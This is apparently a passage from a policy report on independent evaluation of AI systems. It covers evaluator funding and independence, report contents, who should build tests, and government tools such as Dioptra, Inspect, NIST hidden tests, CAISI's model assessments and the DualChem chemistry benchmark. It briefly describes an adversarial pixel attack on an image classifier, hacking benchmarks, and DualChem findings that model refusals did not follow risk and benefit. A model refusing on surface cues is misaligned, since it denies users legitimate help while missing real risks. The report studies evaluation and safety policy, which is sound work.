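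A separately governed fund would collect fees from companies and choose the evaluator. Qualified IVOs would bid by submitting plans that set out the question, the system version, the methods and the evidence they needed. The insurer could object to the chosen IVO because of a documented conflict of interest or lack of expertise, but it could not pick another. The fund would pay the IVO as it completed agreed stages of work, whatever the findings.

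The assistant's underlying model comes from another company, so the IVO would need information from both companies. A company that refused a request would have to propose an alternative, and an arbitration authority would make a binding decision. The IVO could also report that it had too little evidence to reach a conclusion. Without this option, a company could benefit from withholding the records most likely to reveal a problem.

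After the evaluation, the company could fix faults and dispute findings. A second IVO, paid from a protected reserve, could review a disputed result. The oversight body would inspect a random sample of evaluations, along with high-stakes ones and any that drew credible complaints. It could order an IVO to repeat poor work at the IVO's own expense, or it could withdraw the IVO's licence.

This would deal with more conflicts than AEF-1 can, but it requires several institutions that do not exist or have no authority over AI. It may also be slow. Kalkar and colleagues note that leading developers release a new model about every two months and that an updated model needs a fresh assessment. An evaluation that took four months could be two releases out of date by the time it was published. They suggest starting with requirements that somebody can already check, such as expertise and quality management,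 and adding others as methods improve.

Some governments have begun to define these qualifications. California has created a voluntary designation for IVOs, and Illinois will require annual audits of large developers from 2028. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) invited experts to a workshop on how independent and qualified the evaluators of the riskiest general-purpose models should be. The Commission has since presented a report on it, *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

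### What a report should contain

Even a well-run evaluation is of little use if its report omits what readers need to interpret it. Developers and evaluators publish results in incompatible formats and often leave out basic details. Three proposals would require reports to include overlapping but different information.

| Proposal | Main contents of the report |
|---|---|
| Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* | Metrics, datasets and test procedure; configuration of the system; uncertainty, limitations and possible errors |
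| Brundage and colleagues | Scope; level of assurance; conclusions; reasoning; recommendations |
| Kalkar and colleagues | Version and components; permitted and excluded uses; users and who makes the decisions; data and outside tools; controls; anything left out of the review |

The Canadian list would suit a benchmark, which another team might want to repeat. The other two deal more with how far a reader can rely on the conclusion. A report on the insurance assistant could meet the Canadian requirements without stating whether the result applied to the version that handles claims.

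None of these proposals requires evaluators to publish everything. The Canadian advice is to withhold details that could enable misuse or spoil the test. Kalkar and colleagues suggest giving the full report to the company and the oversight body, and giving the public a structured statement of what the IVO tested, the result and its limitations. Standards bodies would receive anonymous information about recurring failures, which would help them improve the methods.

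Participants in a discussion recorded by the UK AI Security Institute thought report templates for third-party evaluators could be useful but were unsure how flexible they should be. A possible compromise is to require a few fields for every evaluation, with extra ones for each type. For example, an uplift trial would need a field for what the control group could use, but that field would not apply to a benchmark. METR's table of missing evidence would be worth including in every template.

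Readers also need a description of the model itself. In July 2026 NIST released an initial draft on the public documentation of AI models and data, one of the zero drafts it is preparing for standards organisations. Unlike the findings in an evaluation report, much of this information has to come from the developer. An evaluator can measure how often a model makes mistakes but usually cannot find out where its training data came from. Kalkar and colleagues cite research that found developers reported little about the origins of their data, their labour practices and their environmental impact. Using the same version number in the documentation and the evaluation report would at least let readers confirm that both describe the same model.

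### Can a code of conduct make evaluators independent?

Critics of voluntary codes argue that good conduct is not enough while developers control access and fees. An evaluator can follow every rule in AEF-1 and still know that it may get no more work after a harsh report. Credit ratings are the usual precedent. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid agencies to rate their securities, and a bank that did not get the top rating from one agency could go to another. Many securities backed by risky mortgages received top ratings.

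A company's choice of evaluator can mislead the public even if every evaluator is honest. If each one has an independent one-in-five chance of missing a serious fault, a company that hires five has a 67 per cent chance of getting at least one clean report (1 − 0.8⁵). It can then publish that report and keep the others private. A better code of conduct for evaluators would not help, because none of them has broken one. Companies could instead be required to register every evaluation before it starts, much as Hong and colleagues registered the main outcome of their biology trial.

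METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic even though it depended on Anthropic for access, which is evidence against the strongest form of the criticism. But this is only one case, and outsiders cannot tell how many reports evaluators have softened to protect their relationships with developers.

Accreditation would show that an evaluator was competent and give it a status it could lose. It would not remove the incentive to please clients, which credit-rating agencies had even though the government designated them. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* therefore proposes that one independent body handle both accreditation and funding.

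Whether pooled funding works depends on who controls the pool and whether companies can leave it. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* suggests that leading AI companies pay into a common fund. The Frontier Model Forum would start the fund by convening its founding members and providing the first money. This could be set up quickly, but a company that disliked the results could stop contributing. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about users' posts, has a similar weakness because it relies on Meta for further money, although Meta initially put $130 million into an irrevocable trust for it. Kalkar and colleagues prefer compulsory fees like those that fund the supervision of American financial auditors. A company that refuses to pay those fees faces legal action.

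METR's assessment of Mythos 5.1 was unpaid, so neither kind of fund would have changed it much. Anthropic's influence came from controlling access and having the chance to edit the text. Assigning evaluators would stop companies from shopping for a favourable report, but the evaluators would still need rights to information and publication. Developers are unlikely to grant both rights voluntarily, so guaranteeing them probably requires a law.

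Legal protection for good-faith testing would help people who have no agreement with the developer. A *safe harbour* protects researchers from lawsuits or account bans if they follow agreed rules. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that no major developer then offered comprehensive protection and that company policies often discouraged outside testing. With a safe harbour, researchers could report faults in public products without worrying about losing future invitations from the developer. They still could not examine unreleased models or internal records, so they could check some of the embedded evaluators' work but not replace it.

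Social and cultural ties can bias evaluators, as money and access can. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* describes such ties between evaluators and developers' staff, who often have similar ideas about which risks matter. An evaluator with no financial conflict could therefore overlook the same problem as the developer. In its letter, the AI Evaluator Forum asks developers to embed several organisations with different expertise and let them publish their disagreements. This would help most if some of the organisations came from outside the existing circle of AI evaluators. For the insurance assistant, that might mean including someone who has spent years handling customers' complaints.

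## Who should build a test: the criteria

An independent evaluator still needs a test to run, and whoever writes the tasks, scoring rules and software determines which faults the test can find. A government agency that wants a new test can build it itself, build it with contractors, pay others to build it, or leave the job to AI companies.

Governments mostly leave assessment to the companies. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) covers 136 legal and policy provisions. Of these, 90 provide for self-assessment and only 30, including some of those 90, allow assessment by an independent third party.

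### Why companies build too few shared tests

Suppose a testing toolkit would cost $1 million to build and would save each of 20 insurers $100,000. The toolkit is worth building, since the savings total $2 million, but no single insurer will spend $1 million to save $100,000. They could pay $50,000 each, but if the finished toolkit is free to everyone, each insurer does better by letting the others pay, which economists call free-riding. The free toolkit would be a *public good*, something people can use without paying for it and without leaving less for others.

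Esposito and Zhang (2026) apply the argument to benchmarks in *The Benchmark Ceiling*. A good benchmark helps researchers, regulators and buyers who contributed nothing to it, so its producer captures only a fraction α of its total value. The producer stops spending when another dollar would earn it less than a dollar in return, even if that dollar would create more than a dollar of value for everyone combined.

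The shortfall can be large. Suppose spending *I* million dollars on a benchmark produces 4√*I* million dollars of total value. The best amount to spend is $4 million, because beyond that point an extra dollar adds less than a dollar of value. A producer that captures a quarter of the value will spend only $250,000, one-sixteenth as much.

Benchmarks also become less useful as models improve, because easy questions stop distinguishing between models and only experts, who are scarce, can write harder ones. Esposito and Zhang studied pay on micro1, a platform where professionals train and evaluate AI. The premium over workers' usual pay was about 28 percentage points higher for the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest quarter.

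The argument is older than AI testing. Tassey (2008), writing as an economist at NIST, made it about measurement in general in *The Roles and Economic Impacts of Technology Infrastructure*. He reported that in 19 NIST studies the benefits averaged 44 times the costs. That ratio is weak evidence about AI, because NIST was studying its own work in established industries and an average over past projects does not predict the return on the next one. But according to Tassey, companies wanted the help too. The Semiconductor Industry Association named the inability to measure very small features as one of the biggest barriers to shrinking circuits, and looked to the government, particularly NIST, for support.

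Tassey called measurement a "quasi-public" good, meaning that industry and government each have to supply part of it. But Tassey had argued in an earlier paper, *Underinvestment in Public Good Technologies* (2005), that research often earning more for society than for the company that pays for it does not by itself prove that companies invest too little. A government should first identify what is holding companies back and estimate the cost to the economy. It also has to show that public research is "a complement rather than a substitute" for private work.

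Private suppliers can sometimes solve the problem by finding a way to charge. In 1974 the economist Ronald Coase pointed out that private owners had run some British lighthouses, then a textbook example of a public good, on fees from ships in port, though they needed the Crown's permission to collect them. The owner of a hidden benchmark can likewise charge developers to take it. Even where the public-goods argument works, it justifies only paying for the test with public money, not having civil servants write it.

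Companies may also have too little incentive to test their own models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that many of the harms fall on people other than the developer and its customers, and that a company that delays a release for more testing may lose business to less cautious competitors. A free toolkit would make testing cheaper, but only a rule or liability would make the company bear the cost of those harms.

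### Four approaches and the criteria for choosing

The fullest guide to the choice is *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025), which compares the four approaches as follows.

| Approach | Advantages | Disadvantages |
|---|---|---|
| A government institute builds the test | Security, independence, access to classified information | Expensive; does little to develop other evaluators |
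| The institute builds it with contractors | Specialised skills, easier oversight, access to classified information | Expensive; takes effort to coordinate |
| An institute or AI company funds third parties | More evaluators, repeated work by different teams, room for experiments | Less quality control and public accountability |
| An AI company builds it | High expertise, low cost | Conflict of interest; less oversight |

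The third row combines grants from AI companies with grants from foundations. These differ in independence, because a grant from an AI company can create the same conflict of interest as a fee. Open Philanthropy, a foundation, offered grants of $200,000 to $5 million for work on evaluations. The British and American governments have used benchmarks from its earlier funding round, including the hacking test Cybench, to test models before release.

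Funding alone may not make a test independent. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) examined twelve African evaluation projects and found that teams that designed a test but did not control the computing power, data, funding and model access behind it had at most partial independence. A funder that wants an independent test should therefore secure those resources for the life of the project.

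The abstract of the paper by Thurnherr and colleagues promises nine criteria for choosing between the approaches, but the text numbers eight. Four depend on the risk:

- **Expertise in the risk.** A test about viruses needs virologists, who may be rare.
- **Secrecy.** Some tests require classified data and people with security clearance. Thurnherr and colleagues warn against exaggerating this, since evaluators can test much of a model's ability to help with dangerous biology using public knowledge.
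- **Urgency.** If harm could come soon and no adequate test exists, the quickest builder should do the work.
- **Incentives.** The worse the possible harm, the more the builder's interests should match the public's. If companies and private evaluators both have other incentives, public bodies should do more.

The other four depend on the method:

- **Access to the model.** A set of questions for any model needs little access, but a test that involves refining attacks on one model needs a lot. Builders also need more access to test models that anyone can download, because a criminal could retrain such a model. A closed model's parameters could leak, so it sometimes needs the same treatment.
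- **Cost.** The builder must be able to afford the experts, data and computing power.
- **Expertise in the method.** Examples are skill in prompting models or studying their internal workings.
- **Verifiability.** A public body can more easily check someone else's test if the builder documents it, follows accepted practice, or has had other researchers repeat the work.

Thurnherr and colleagues then sort the candidates in two steps. They first ask who can build the test, given the skills, secrecy and access it requires. Among those who can, they look for the most suitable by asking who would produce an effective test fastest and who is independent enough for the risk. If a candidate's interests conflict with the public's, they also ask whether a public body would notice a test that did not work, and how soon.

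### What other industries do

This sorting process is adapted from *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024), which compared auditing in nine fields: aircraft, medical software, radio devices, company accounts, securities, large online platforms, and cybersecurity for nuclear plants, defence contractors and power grids. All the cases were American except online platforms, for which the paper used EU rules. It divided each audit into developing the method, collecting the evidence and judging it.

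Public bodies tended to do more in fields where failures could badly hurt outsiders, the risks were uncertain, claims were expensive to check and the information was sensitive. They also did more where a few firms dominated the market. In aviation, public bodies are heavily involved in all three steps. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the public body checks only the auditors.

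Stein and colleagues conclude that public bodies should be directly involved in the most critical AI tests, especially those that require access to a model's internals. Private auditors under public oversight could handle most checks of a company's management and security, along with simpler benchmarks. An institute in a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of staff for this work.

The study describes who does the auditing but does not measure whether the audits work. Aviation's arrangement may be as much a result of history as of good design. The ratings are also based on rough proxies, such as using the number of news search results to measure public concern.

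The rating for AI is the least certain. Stein and colleagues rated each field on several conditions, using a scale from 1 to 3. Securities averaged 1.5 and nuclear cybersecurity 2.66, but advanced AI could be anywhere from 1.7 to 2.86. Someone could therefore use the framework to argue for mostly private testing if they think advanced AI is only slightly more demanding to audit than securities, or for a large public institute if they compare it with nuclear power.

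### Three tests, three builders

The criteria give clearer answers for particular tests. The table applies them to a test of whether a model can give detailed instructions for an advanced biological weapon, a general toolkit for running benchmarks, and an assessment of a hospital assistant that ranks arriving patients by urgency.

| | Weapons test | Benchmark toolkit | Triage assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
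| Skills needed | Weapons science, attacking models | Software engineering | Emergency medicine, knowledge of the hospital |
| Sensitive information | Classified research | None | Patient records |
| Access needed | Deep access to the model | Any model | The assistant in use and its developer's records |
| Can outsiders check the test? | Hardly | Easily, if the code is public | Partly |
| Best builder | Government institute | Any competent team | Hospital and outside evaluator |

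Thurnherr and colleagues use the weapons test as one of their examples and assign it to government institutes and related public bodies. Few others could legally see the material. If the institute lacks people skilled at attacking models, it can hire contractors with clearance.

Suppose the government wants to know only whether a model helps people make a biological weapon using public information. An uplift trial could answer that without classified data or deep access to the model. Thurnherr and colleagues would then recommend funding several third parties to build the test, and possibly also requiring AI companies to build tests that a public body can verify. The potential harm is still very large, but the builder changes because the test no longer requires secrecy or deep access.

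Almost any good software team could build the toolkit, so the first step of the sort excludes hardly anyone. A company's conflict of interest also matters less than it would for a secret test, because anyone can inspect public code. The criteria do not cover the remaining issue of whether somebody would build and maintain the toolkit without public money. If a company already publishes a good one, an agency will probably achieve more by improving it than by writing a competitor. Public funding makes more sense if nobody will commit to maintaining the toolkit or if evaluators fear relying on a developer they have to test.

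The four approaches suit the triage assistant badly because they leave out the hospital, which has the patients, the records and the nurses who will follow or ignore the assistant's advice. Stein and colleagues also exclude audits of finished products. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023) gives AI developers the main responsibility for testing what a system can do, but suggests that third parties may be well placed to study how people interact with it in high-stakes fields. An outside evaluator could design the assessment with the hospital's doctors and compare the assistant's rankings with what later happened to the patients.

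The hospital would still need information from the developer. Kalkar and colleagues describe how Michigan's unemployment agency relied on an outside company for data about its automated system. When the state's auditor requested data, the agency could not supply it in complete and credible form or on time, which delayed later audits. A hospital's contract with the developer should therefore give the evaluator a right to such data.

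A national agency could not do all this work. If 3,000 hospitals each needed two assessors for a month, the work would take 500 people a full year, and it could have to be repeated after a major update to the assistant. The agency could instead pay for a shared method and a common set of invented patient cases, and leave each hospital to collect its own evidence. If the assistant is legally a medical device, the medical regulator would judge that evidence. In the American regime that Stein and colleagues studied, technical specialists make up more than 70 per cent of the regulator's auditing teams.

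### When speed and independence conflict

In all three cases, one or two criteria were enough to decide who should build the test. The choice is harder when whoever can build the test fastest also has the most to gain from a good result, as will often be the case when an AI company tests for a new danger.

Suppose a company can build a test in three months and an agency in twelve. Checking the company's test takes another month, and if it is faulty, the agency has to build one from scratch. With a one-in-four chance of a fault, the company route takes seven months on average (4 + 0.25 × 12). It is faster on average than the agency route as long as fewer than two-thirds of such tests are faulty.

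That calculation assumes the check catches every fault. If it misses one, the government has a bad test after four months and may rely on it for years. When speed and independence conflict, the most important judgment is therefore whether the government can verify the test. It can accept a test from a company with a stake in the results if it can find out quickly whether the test works. If it cannot find out and the risk is severe, it should build the test itself or pay someone with less at stake, even if that takes longer.

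A classified test is hard for outsiders to check even when a public body builds it, as with the National Security Agency's cyber benchmark. A second government team with the right clearance could at least try to reproduce the results.

### The case for a larger public role

Supporters of public testing usually cite independence first. Esposito and Zhang call flattering benchmarks "the normal condition of evaluation design" when the makers of a product control or fund its tests. A company can produce such a benchmark without falsifying anything, by including the tasks its model does well and retiring the ones that make it look bad. Stein and colleagues likewise warn that private auditors produce poor work when they share their clients' conflicts of interest.

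A government that wants its own companies to win could choose tasks just as selectively, and the mission of NIST's testing centre includes securing American dominance of international AI standards. Public control in one country also does little to help evaluators elsewhere. Adan and colleagues examined three joint tests by the international network of government institutes and found that the institutes leading each test also ran the models. Kenya's institute moved from labelling data to designing tasks, but the researchers found no record of it running a model.

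Secrecy is a stronger argument for building tests inside government, because only governments can give people access to classified information. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) consulted more than 20 leaders and experts, who ranked public-private partnerships sixth in importance among measures for AI security. The paper argues that joint investment allows protection beyond "what any single organization could achieve alone". The same group ranked specifications for top-level red teaming second for cost-effectiveness. Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells red teaming, and the paper discloses that the company could profit from the recommendations. In any case, the argument for partnerships supports working with contractors more than building everything inside government.

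A public agency could also keep test questions hidden without having a model of its own to promote. Esposito and Zhang recommend hiding the questions in use but publishing the procedures, including who writes the questions, how the organisers check for leaks and when they retire old items. But a non-profit can also keep questions hidden, and doing so does not always make a benchmark more useful. Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, simulated a market with six AI developers and 51 groups of customers. Hiding the benchmarks' questions and weightings narrowed the gap between scores and customer satisfaction on most benchmarks but widened it on a few. They offer the simulation as a source of hypotheses, so it is a reason to check hidden tests against users' experience rather than abandon them.

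### The case for a smaller one

Slowness alone does not rule out a large public role in building tests, because a slow agency can hire a fast contractor, and a company's early results are of little use to a government that cannot verify them. Critics of such a role say that governments are too slow. Thurnherr and colleagues, who want public bodies to build some tests, accept that "bureaucratic inertia" can delay specialised work in new fields, and that private firms are freer to take risks on work that may not produce results soon. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' association, prefers outside assessors to confirm and supplement companies' own evaluations.

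Pay is harder to fix. Kalkar and colleagues want to protect the body that licenses evaluators from "political shifts, funding restrictions, and salary caps", and an agency that builds tests faces the same problems. The experts it needs for the hardest questions can also earn the most elsewhere. Stein and colleagues suggest keeping a pool of accredited specialists from universities and companies for the agency to call on. This would ease the shortage of experts, although some of those specialists would have conflicts of interest.

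Free-market critics also worry that governments will crowd out private evaluators, since few customers will pay for something the government gives away. Brundage and colleagues could name only a handful of specialised private evaluators at the start of 2026, so governments had few firms to displace, but a free public test could still discourage new ones from entering. The risk is greatest when an agency gives away finished assessments that companies would have bought. A free toolkit is more likely to help private evaluators, because it lowers their costs and they can still charge for their judgment.

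The last objection is that public institutes are exposed to political pressure. Thurnherr and colleagues fear that a public institute could become a "single point of failure" if it lost its funding. A government can also change an institute's mission or suppress its findings. NIST never published the report on its 2024 red-teaming exercise, reportedly for political reasons. Private evaluators face pressure from companies, so the best protection is probably to have several test builders who depend on different funders. This costs more and duplicates some work, but a second test can reveal mistakes in the first.

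### Twelve ways to build a market

Having several builders requires a larger supply of evaluators. Thurnherr and colleagues propose twelve measures that public bodies could take.

| Aim | Measures |
|---|---|
| Make tests easier to build and check | 1. Publish tools such as Inspect. 2. Develop ways for researchers to study models without exposing trade secrets. 3. Build tools that check whether a test works. 4. Give academics money and computing power. |
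| Agree on what is expected | 5. Bring test builders together to compare methods. 6. Standardise the documentation of tests and results. 7. Publish guidelines on which tests are needed. |
| Reduce legal and commercial risk | 8. Clarify evaluators' liability, or take it on for a time. 9. Accredit evaluators. 10. Negotiate with AI companies on evaluators' behalf. |
| Put duties on AI companies | 11. Require reports on the tests they develop. 12. Require them to build certain tests. |

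If guidelines are too specific, evaluators may stop experimenting with other approaches. Meetings limited to established organisations will not help newcomers, and accreditation may do little for a firm that still cannot get access to a model.

Negotiating on evaluators' behalf looks the most useful for independence, because it addresses both access and the fear of losing it. *AISIs' Roles in Domestic and International Governance* (Ziosi, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) reports that experts at a workshop also saw coordinating third parties as a role for government institutes. An institute that negotiates many contracts would learn which terms companies refuse, which no single evaluator can see. But the institute's own access often depends on voluntary agreements, so it may have little to bargain with.

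Most of the twelve measures increase the supply of tests, but a market also needs customers. Connecticut's pilot scheme, which Kalkar and colleagues describe, gives companies a reason to buy tests by letting those whose systems pass verification use the result as supporting evidence in a civil case. A federal discussion draft from June 2026 would instead protect evaluators from lawsuits, except for wilful misconduct. This could attract new firms, but it would also protect careless ones, so it would need to come with inspections of evaluators' work.

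Thurnherr and colleagues think direct support, such as quick grants and government liability, should last two to four years. After that, they want public bodies to concentrate on overseeing the evaluators. The paper's 15 contributors include staff of UK AISI and of the evaluators Apollo Research and SecureBio, and these organisations could benefit from the support. A government could set the end date when it awards the first grants, before the recipients come to depend on them.

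## What governments have built alone and with companies

Governments have built several tests and tools that show how these choices turn out in practice. NIST and the UK AI Security Institute built some of them alone. NIST also has agreements with Scale AI, which sells training data and testing services; OpenMined, a non-profit that develops software for analysing confidential data; and developers of the most advanced models.

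| Case | Designer | Who paid | Who holds the test data | Who can use it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dioptra | NIST | US government | Each user | Anyone | Free software |
| Inspect | UK AISI | UK government | Each user | Anyone | Free software, which CAISSI also uses |
| AI Technology Evaluation | NIST and data providers | US government; providers supply data | NIST | Developers who volunteer a model | Three tests and one model's results at launch |
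| Assessments of Chinese models | CAISSI, partly with public benchmarks | US government | CAISSI, for the private tests | Anyone can read the reports | Reports on DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.3 and others |
| DualChem | Scale AI, with advice from CAISSI | Scale, for its own work | Kept private | Mainly government agencies | 600 questions, results for about 30 models |
| OpenMined agreement | OpenMined and CAISSI | OpenMined, for its own work | Each owner keeps its own | The basic software is free | A research plan |
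| Testing agreements | CAISSI and developers | Not public | CAISSI and developers | Government | Mostly unpublished evaluations |

### Two free tools

NIST first released Dioptra in 2022, and its early examples included attacks on image classifiers. NIST published a fuller version in July 2024. *AI Testing*, a guide to that version by the law firm Pillsbury, describes it as a way to find attacks that would reduce a model's performance and to measure the failures they cause.

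Suppose the insurance company uses a model to judge from photographs whether a damaged car is worth repairing. A tester loads the model and a set of labelled photographs into Dioptra and finds that the model is right 95 per cent of the time. The tester then applies an attack that changes the pixels too slightly for a person to notice, and accuracy falls to 40 per cent. In a third run, the tester blurs each photograph a little before giving it to the model. Accuracy under attack recovers to 80 per cent, but accuracy on photographs that were not attacked drops to 92 per cent, so the company has to decide whether the protection is worth losing three points of accuracy on those photographs. Dioptra stores the settings for each run, so a colleague can repeat it or try another defence.

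The law firm Pillsbury advised AI customers to check that their supplier contracts allowed testing with Dioptra, and to consider running it locally to avoid sharing the model with a third party. This shows that lawyers had noticed Dioptra, which is weak evidence that companies were using it.

The evidence is better for Inspect, which UK AISI published in 2024. According to UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, the institute writes its own tests in Inspect and meant other evaluators to use it too. An Inspect test has a dataset of tasks, a *solver* (the procedure for getting an answer from the model) and a *scorer* (which marks the answer). For the 600 insurance questions, the solver could be a single prompt or an agent that searches the policy documents. The company could switch between them without changing the questions or the marking, so any change in the score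 would come from the solver or from chance.

CAISI is one outside user of Inspect. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a report on a Chinese language model, it rewrote ExploitBench, a public hacking test from Carnegie Mellon University, to run in Inspect. It also ran OpenAI's FrontierScience benchmark using the Inspect version that UK AISI publishes. CAISI's own US agency maintains Dioptra, but CAISI probably used the British tool because UK AISI designed it for language models and agents. UK AISI also had to use Inspect for its own urgent work. It aims to finish its lightest tests of a new model within a few days, and a team with that deadline soon discovers which features are missing.

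Sharing software has not made everyone's scores match. CAISSI notes that its results on SWE-bench Verified, the bug-fixing benchmark, tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because it uses different instructions, surrounding software and token limits. On the mathematics benchmarks, GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10 per cent lower without a prompt supplied by its developer. Inspect makes such choices easier to record and copy, but people still have to agree on them.

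### Hidden tests at NIST

The AI Technology Evaluation comes from NIST's Information Technology Laboratory rather than CAISI. The programme aims to be a neutral host for tests, use unpublished data, and measure the best current performance on many tasks, according to its road map (NIST, 2026).

Suppose a hospital has 2,000 scans with confirmed diagnoses and wants to know which model reads them best. If NIST accepted the hospital as a data provider, NIST would run the submitted models on the scans in an environment closed to the models' developers. The hospital would get a comparison without building a test, and the developers would learn how their models did. NIST plans to publish each model's name, score and margin of uncertainty. According to NIST's *FAQs*, the agency protects submitted data and models as controlled unclassified information, a category for sensitive government material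 that is not secret.

The programme started in July 2026 with results for only one model, so it could not yet make any comparisons. In the first phase, NIST will accept very few further tests and models while it works out its procedures. It hopes eventually to run hundreds of tests. The FAQs advise readers not to assume that a model will do equally well on new data, at least while there are so few tasks.

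Participation is voluntary, so a developer that expects a poor result can opt out. NIST also wants to evaluate open-source models, which it could test without their developers volunteering. That would make the published ranking less selective.

NIST has succeeded with this format before. In its face-recognition tests, developers submit software and NIST runs it on photographs the developers have not seen. A 2019 report covered 189 programs from 99 developers and found that many were much more likely to mistake one person for another in some demographic groups than in others. No developer could have made that comparison alone, and few would have paid for it. But face recognition is especially well suited to hidden tests because two photographs either show the same person or they do not. NIST's new programme will work best on tasks with equally definite answers, and will be harder to use for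 judging whether a model gave good medical advice.

### CAISSI's assessments of Chinese models

Most of CAISI's recent public assessments concern Chinese *open-weight* models, whose parameters anyone can download. In 2025 it compared three models from DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. Some were private tests that, according to NIST, the centre had built with universities and other federal agencies. In 2026 it assessed DeepSeek V4 Pro, then GLM-5.2 and later GLM-5.3, both from the Beijing company Z.ai.

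According to its report on GLM-5.2, CAISI downloaded the model and ran it on servers it controlled instead of using Z.ai's online service. It chose a compressed version because Z.ai appeared to serve that version to customers. To check its setup, it reproduced the scores Z.ai had published on two benchmarks. It then ran nine capability tests and separate tests of security and safeguards.

To put models on one scale, CAISI used *item response theory*, a method from educational testing that separates a model's ability from the difficulty of the tasks, as the mixed models in NIST AI 800-3 do. On CAISI's scale, a model 400 points above another has ten times the odds of solving a given task. If the lower-scoring model solves half the tasks of a certain difficulty (odds of one to one), the higher-scoring model solves about 91 per cent of them (ten to one). The method can also estimate a model's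 score on a whole test from only some of its tasks, as CAISI did for DeepSeek V4 Pro on one hacking test.

The centre found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, OpenAI's model from December 2025. Its hacking ability was similar to that of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, from February 2026. The UK AI Security Institute got similar results on its own tasks. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on narrow hacking tasks, but on longer exercises it was closer to Opus 4.5, from November 2025. By this estimate, it trailed the leading closed models by four to seven months.

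The British result is valuable because CAISI is not a neutral judge of Chinese products. Its mission includes assessing adversaries' AI systems, and NIST promised to "ensure continued U.S. leadership in AI" when it announced the 2025 DeepSeek results. UK AISI has less reason to favour American companies, though it depends on them for early access to models.

Companies also cite these assessments. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), written for Anthropic, reports CAISSI's finding that GLM-5.3 was the most capable open-weight model for hacking. Anthropic competes with the model's developer, Z.ai, so the citation is evidence that people use CAISSI's work, not independent support for it.

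CAISSI published its GLM-5.2 assessment 31 days after the model's release and its GLM-5.3 assessment 34 days after. That is quick enough to be useful, even for models that may be out of date within months. CAISSI could work this quickly partly because it already had the tests and did not need Z.ai's permission.

### What a CRADA allows

CAISI can work with outside partners under a *cooperative research and development agreement* (CRADA), a type of contract that Congress created in 1986 to help federal laboratories work with companies. The laboratory can contribute staff, equipment and facilities, but it cannot pay the partner. The partner can contribute the same resources as well as money. The agreement settles in advance who may license any inventions. The laboratory has to protect trade secrets it receives and can keep commercially valuable results of the joint work confidential for up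 to five years.

Because the agency cannot pay, the partner has to expect some other benefit, such as learning what the government wants to test, influencing a method that others later adopt, or improving its chances of winning a paid contract. Granted AI's *NIST's Quiet AI Safety Empire* describes a CRADA with the centre as "a credible signal to regulators, customers, and investors". Granted AI sells help with applying for government money, so it has reason to make such arrangements sound attractive, but this is probably right about why companies sign. The value of that signal also means that a partner's announcement of results is partly an advertisement.

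### DualChem

CAISI's CRADA with Scale dates from February 2025, and its first benchmark, DualChem, appeared 20 months later. Scale's head of policy told FedScoop that the government chose chemistry after Scale asked where to begin. CAISI and other government experts advised on the scope and question categories. Scale wrote the questions with chemists, most of whom had advanced degrees, and had PhD-level experts review them.

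The 600 questions are *dual-use*, meaning the same answer could help someone do legitimate research or cause harm. A question about purifying a compound might come from a student whose experiment has failed or from someone making a poison. Many earlier safety tests used openly malicious requests, which are easier for a model to recognise.

*Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026) reports that more than 30 models averaged about 50 per cent accuracy, and the best reached about 67 per cent. In the project's measurement of uplift, people with bachelor's degrees in chemistry scored about 32 per cent on dual-use tasks without a language model and about 48 per cent with one.

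A rise of 16 points would be substantial, but the announcement gives neither the number of participants nor a margin of error. Sehwag told FedScoop that the aim was to find out how much help a novice could get. Someone with a chemistry degree is not a novice in the usual sense, and a complete beginner might gain more from the model or be unable to follow its answers. The tasks were also questions rather than laboratory work, and the Active Site trial shows that strong scores on such questions may not carry over to the lab.

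Models often identified a question as potentially dual-use but still gave a substantive answer. Sehwag expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but the results did not show this.

A model that says a procedure could be misused and then explains it to a student has arguably behaved well, because every question in DualChem was designed to have a legitimate use. A model that refused all of them would be useless to chemists. It is more worrying that refusals did not follow the balance of risk and benefit, which suggests that models were refusing for other reasons, such as alarming words. Models also rated the severity of questions very differently from the experts, but this is hard to interpret because the announcement does not report how often the experts agreed with each other.

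Nearly everything public about DualChem comes from Scale. FedScoop's article quotes only Scale's staff, one of whom said the company "could easily go build this over and over again" for other subjects. Scale sells evaluations to governments, so it has an interest in that conclusion. It also sells training data to AI developers, and Meta, which develops its own models, bought 49 per cent of the company four months after the CRADA began. None of this shows that the results are wrong, but CAISI could help by publishing its own assessment of the benchmark, including which models it would and would not compare with it.

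### Testing without handing over the data

NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) announced an agreement for joint research on ways to test AI when the data, the model or the benchmark has to stay private. For example, a hospital with confidential records and a developer with a confidential model may both be unwilling to send them to each other.

The work will use OpenMined's free software, PySyft, which lets researchers analyse private data without seeing or copying it, according to ExecutiveGov. In a typical arrangement, a hospital publishes invented records in the same format as its real ones. An evaluator uses them to write a program and sends it to the hospital, which checks the program and runs it on the real records. The evaluator receives only the result, such as the share of patients for whom the model missed a serious condition.

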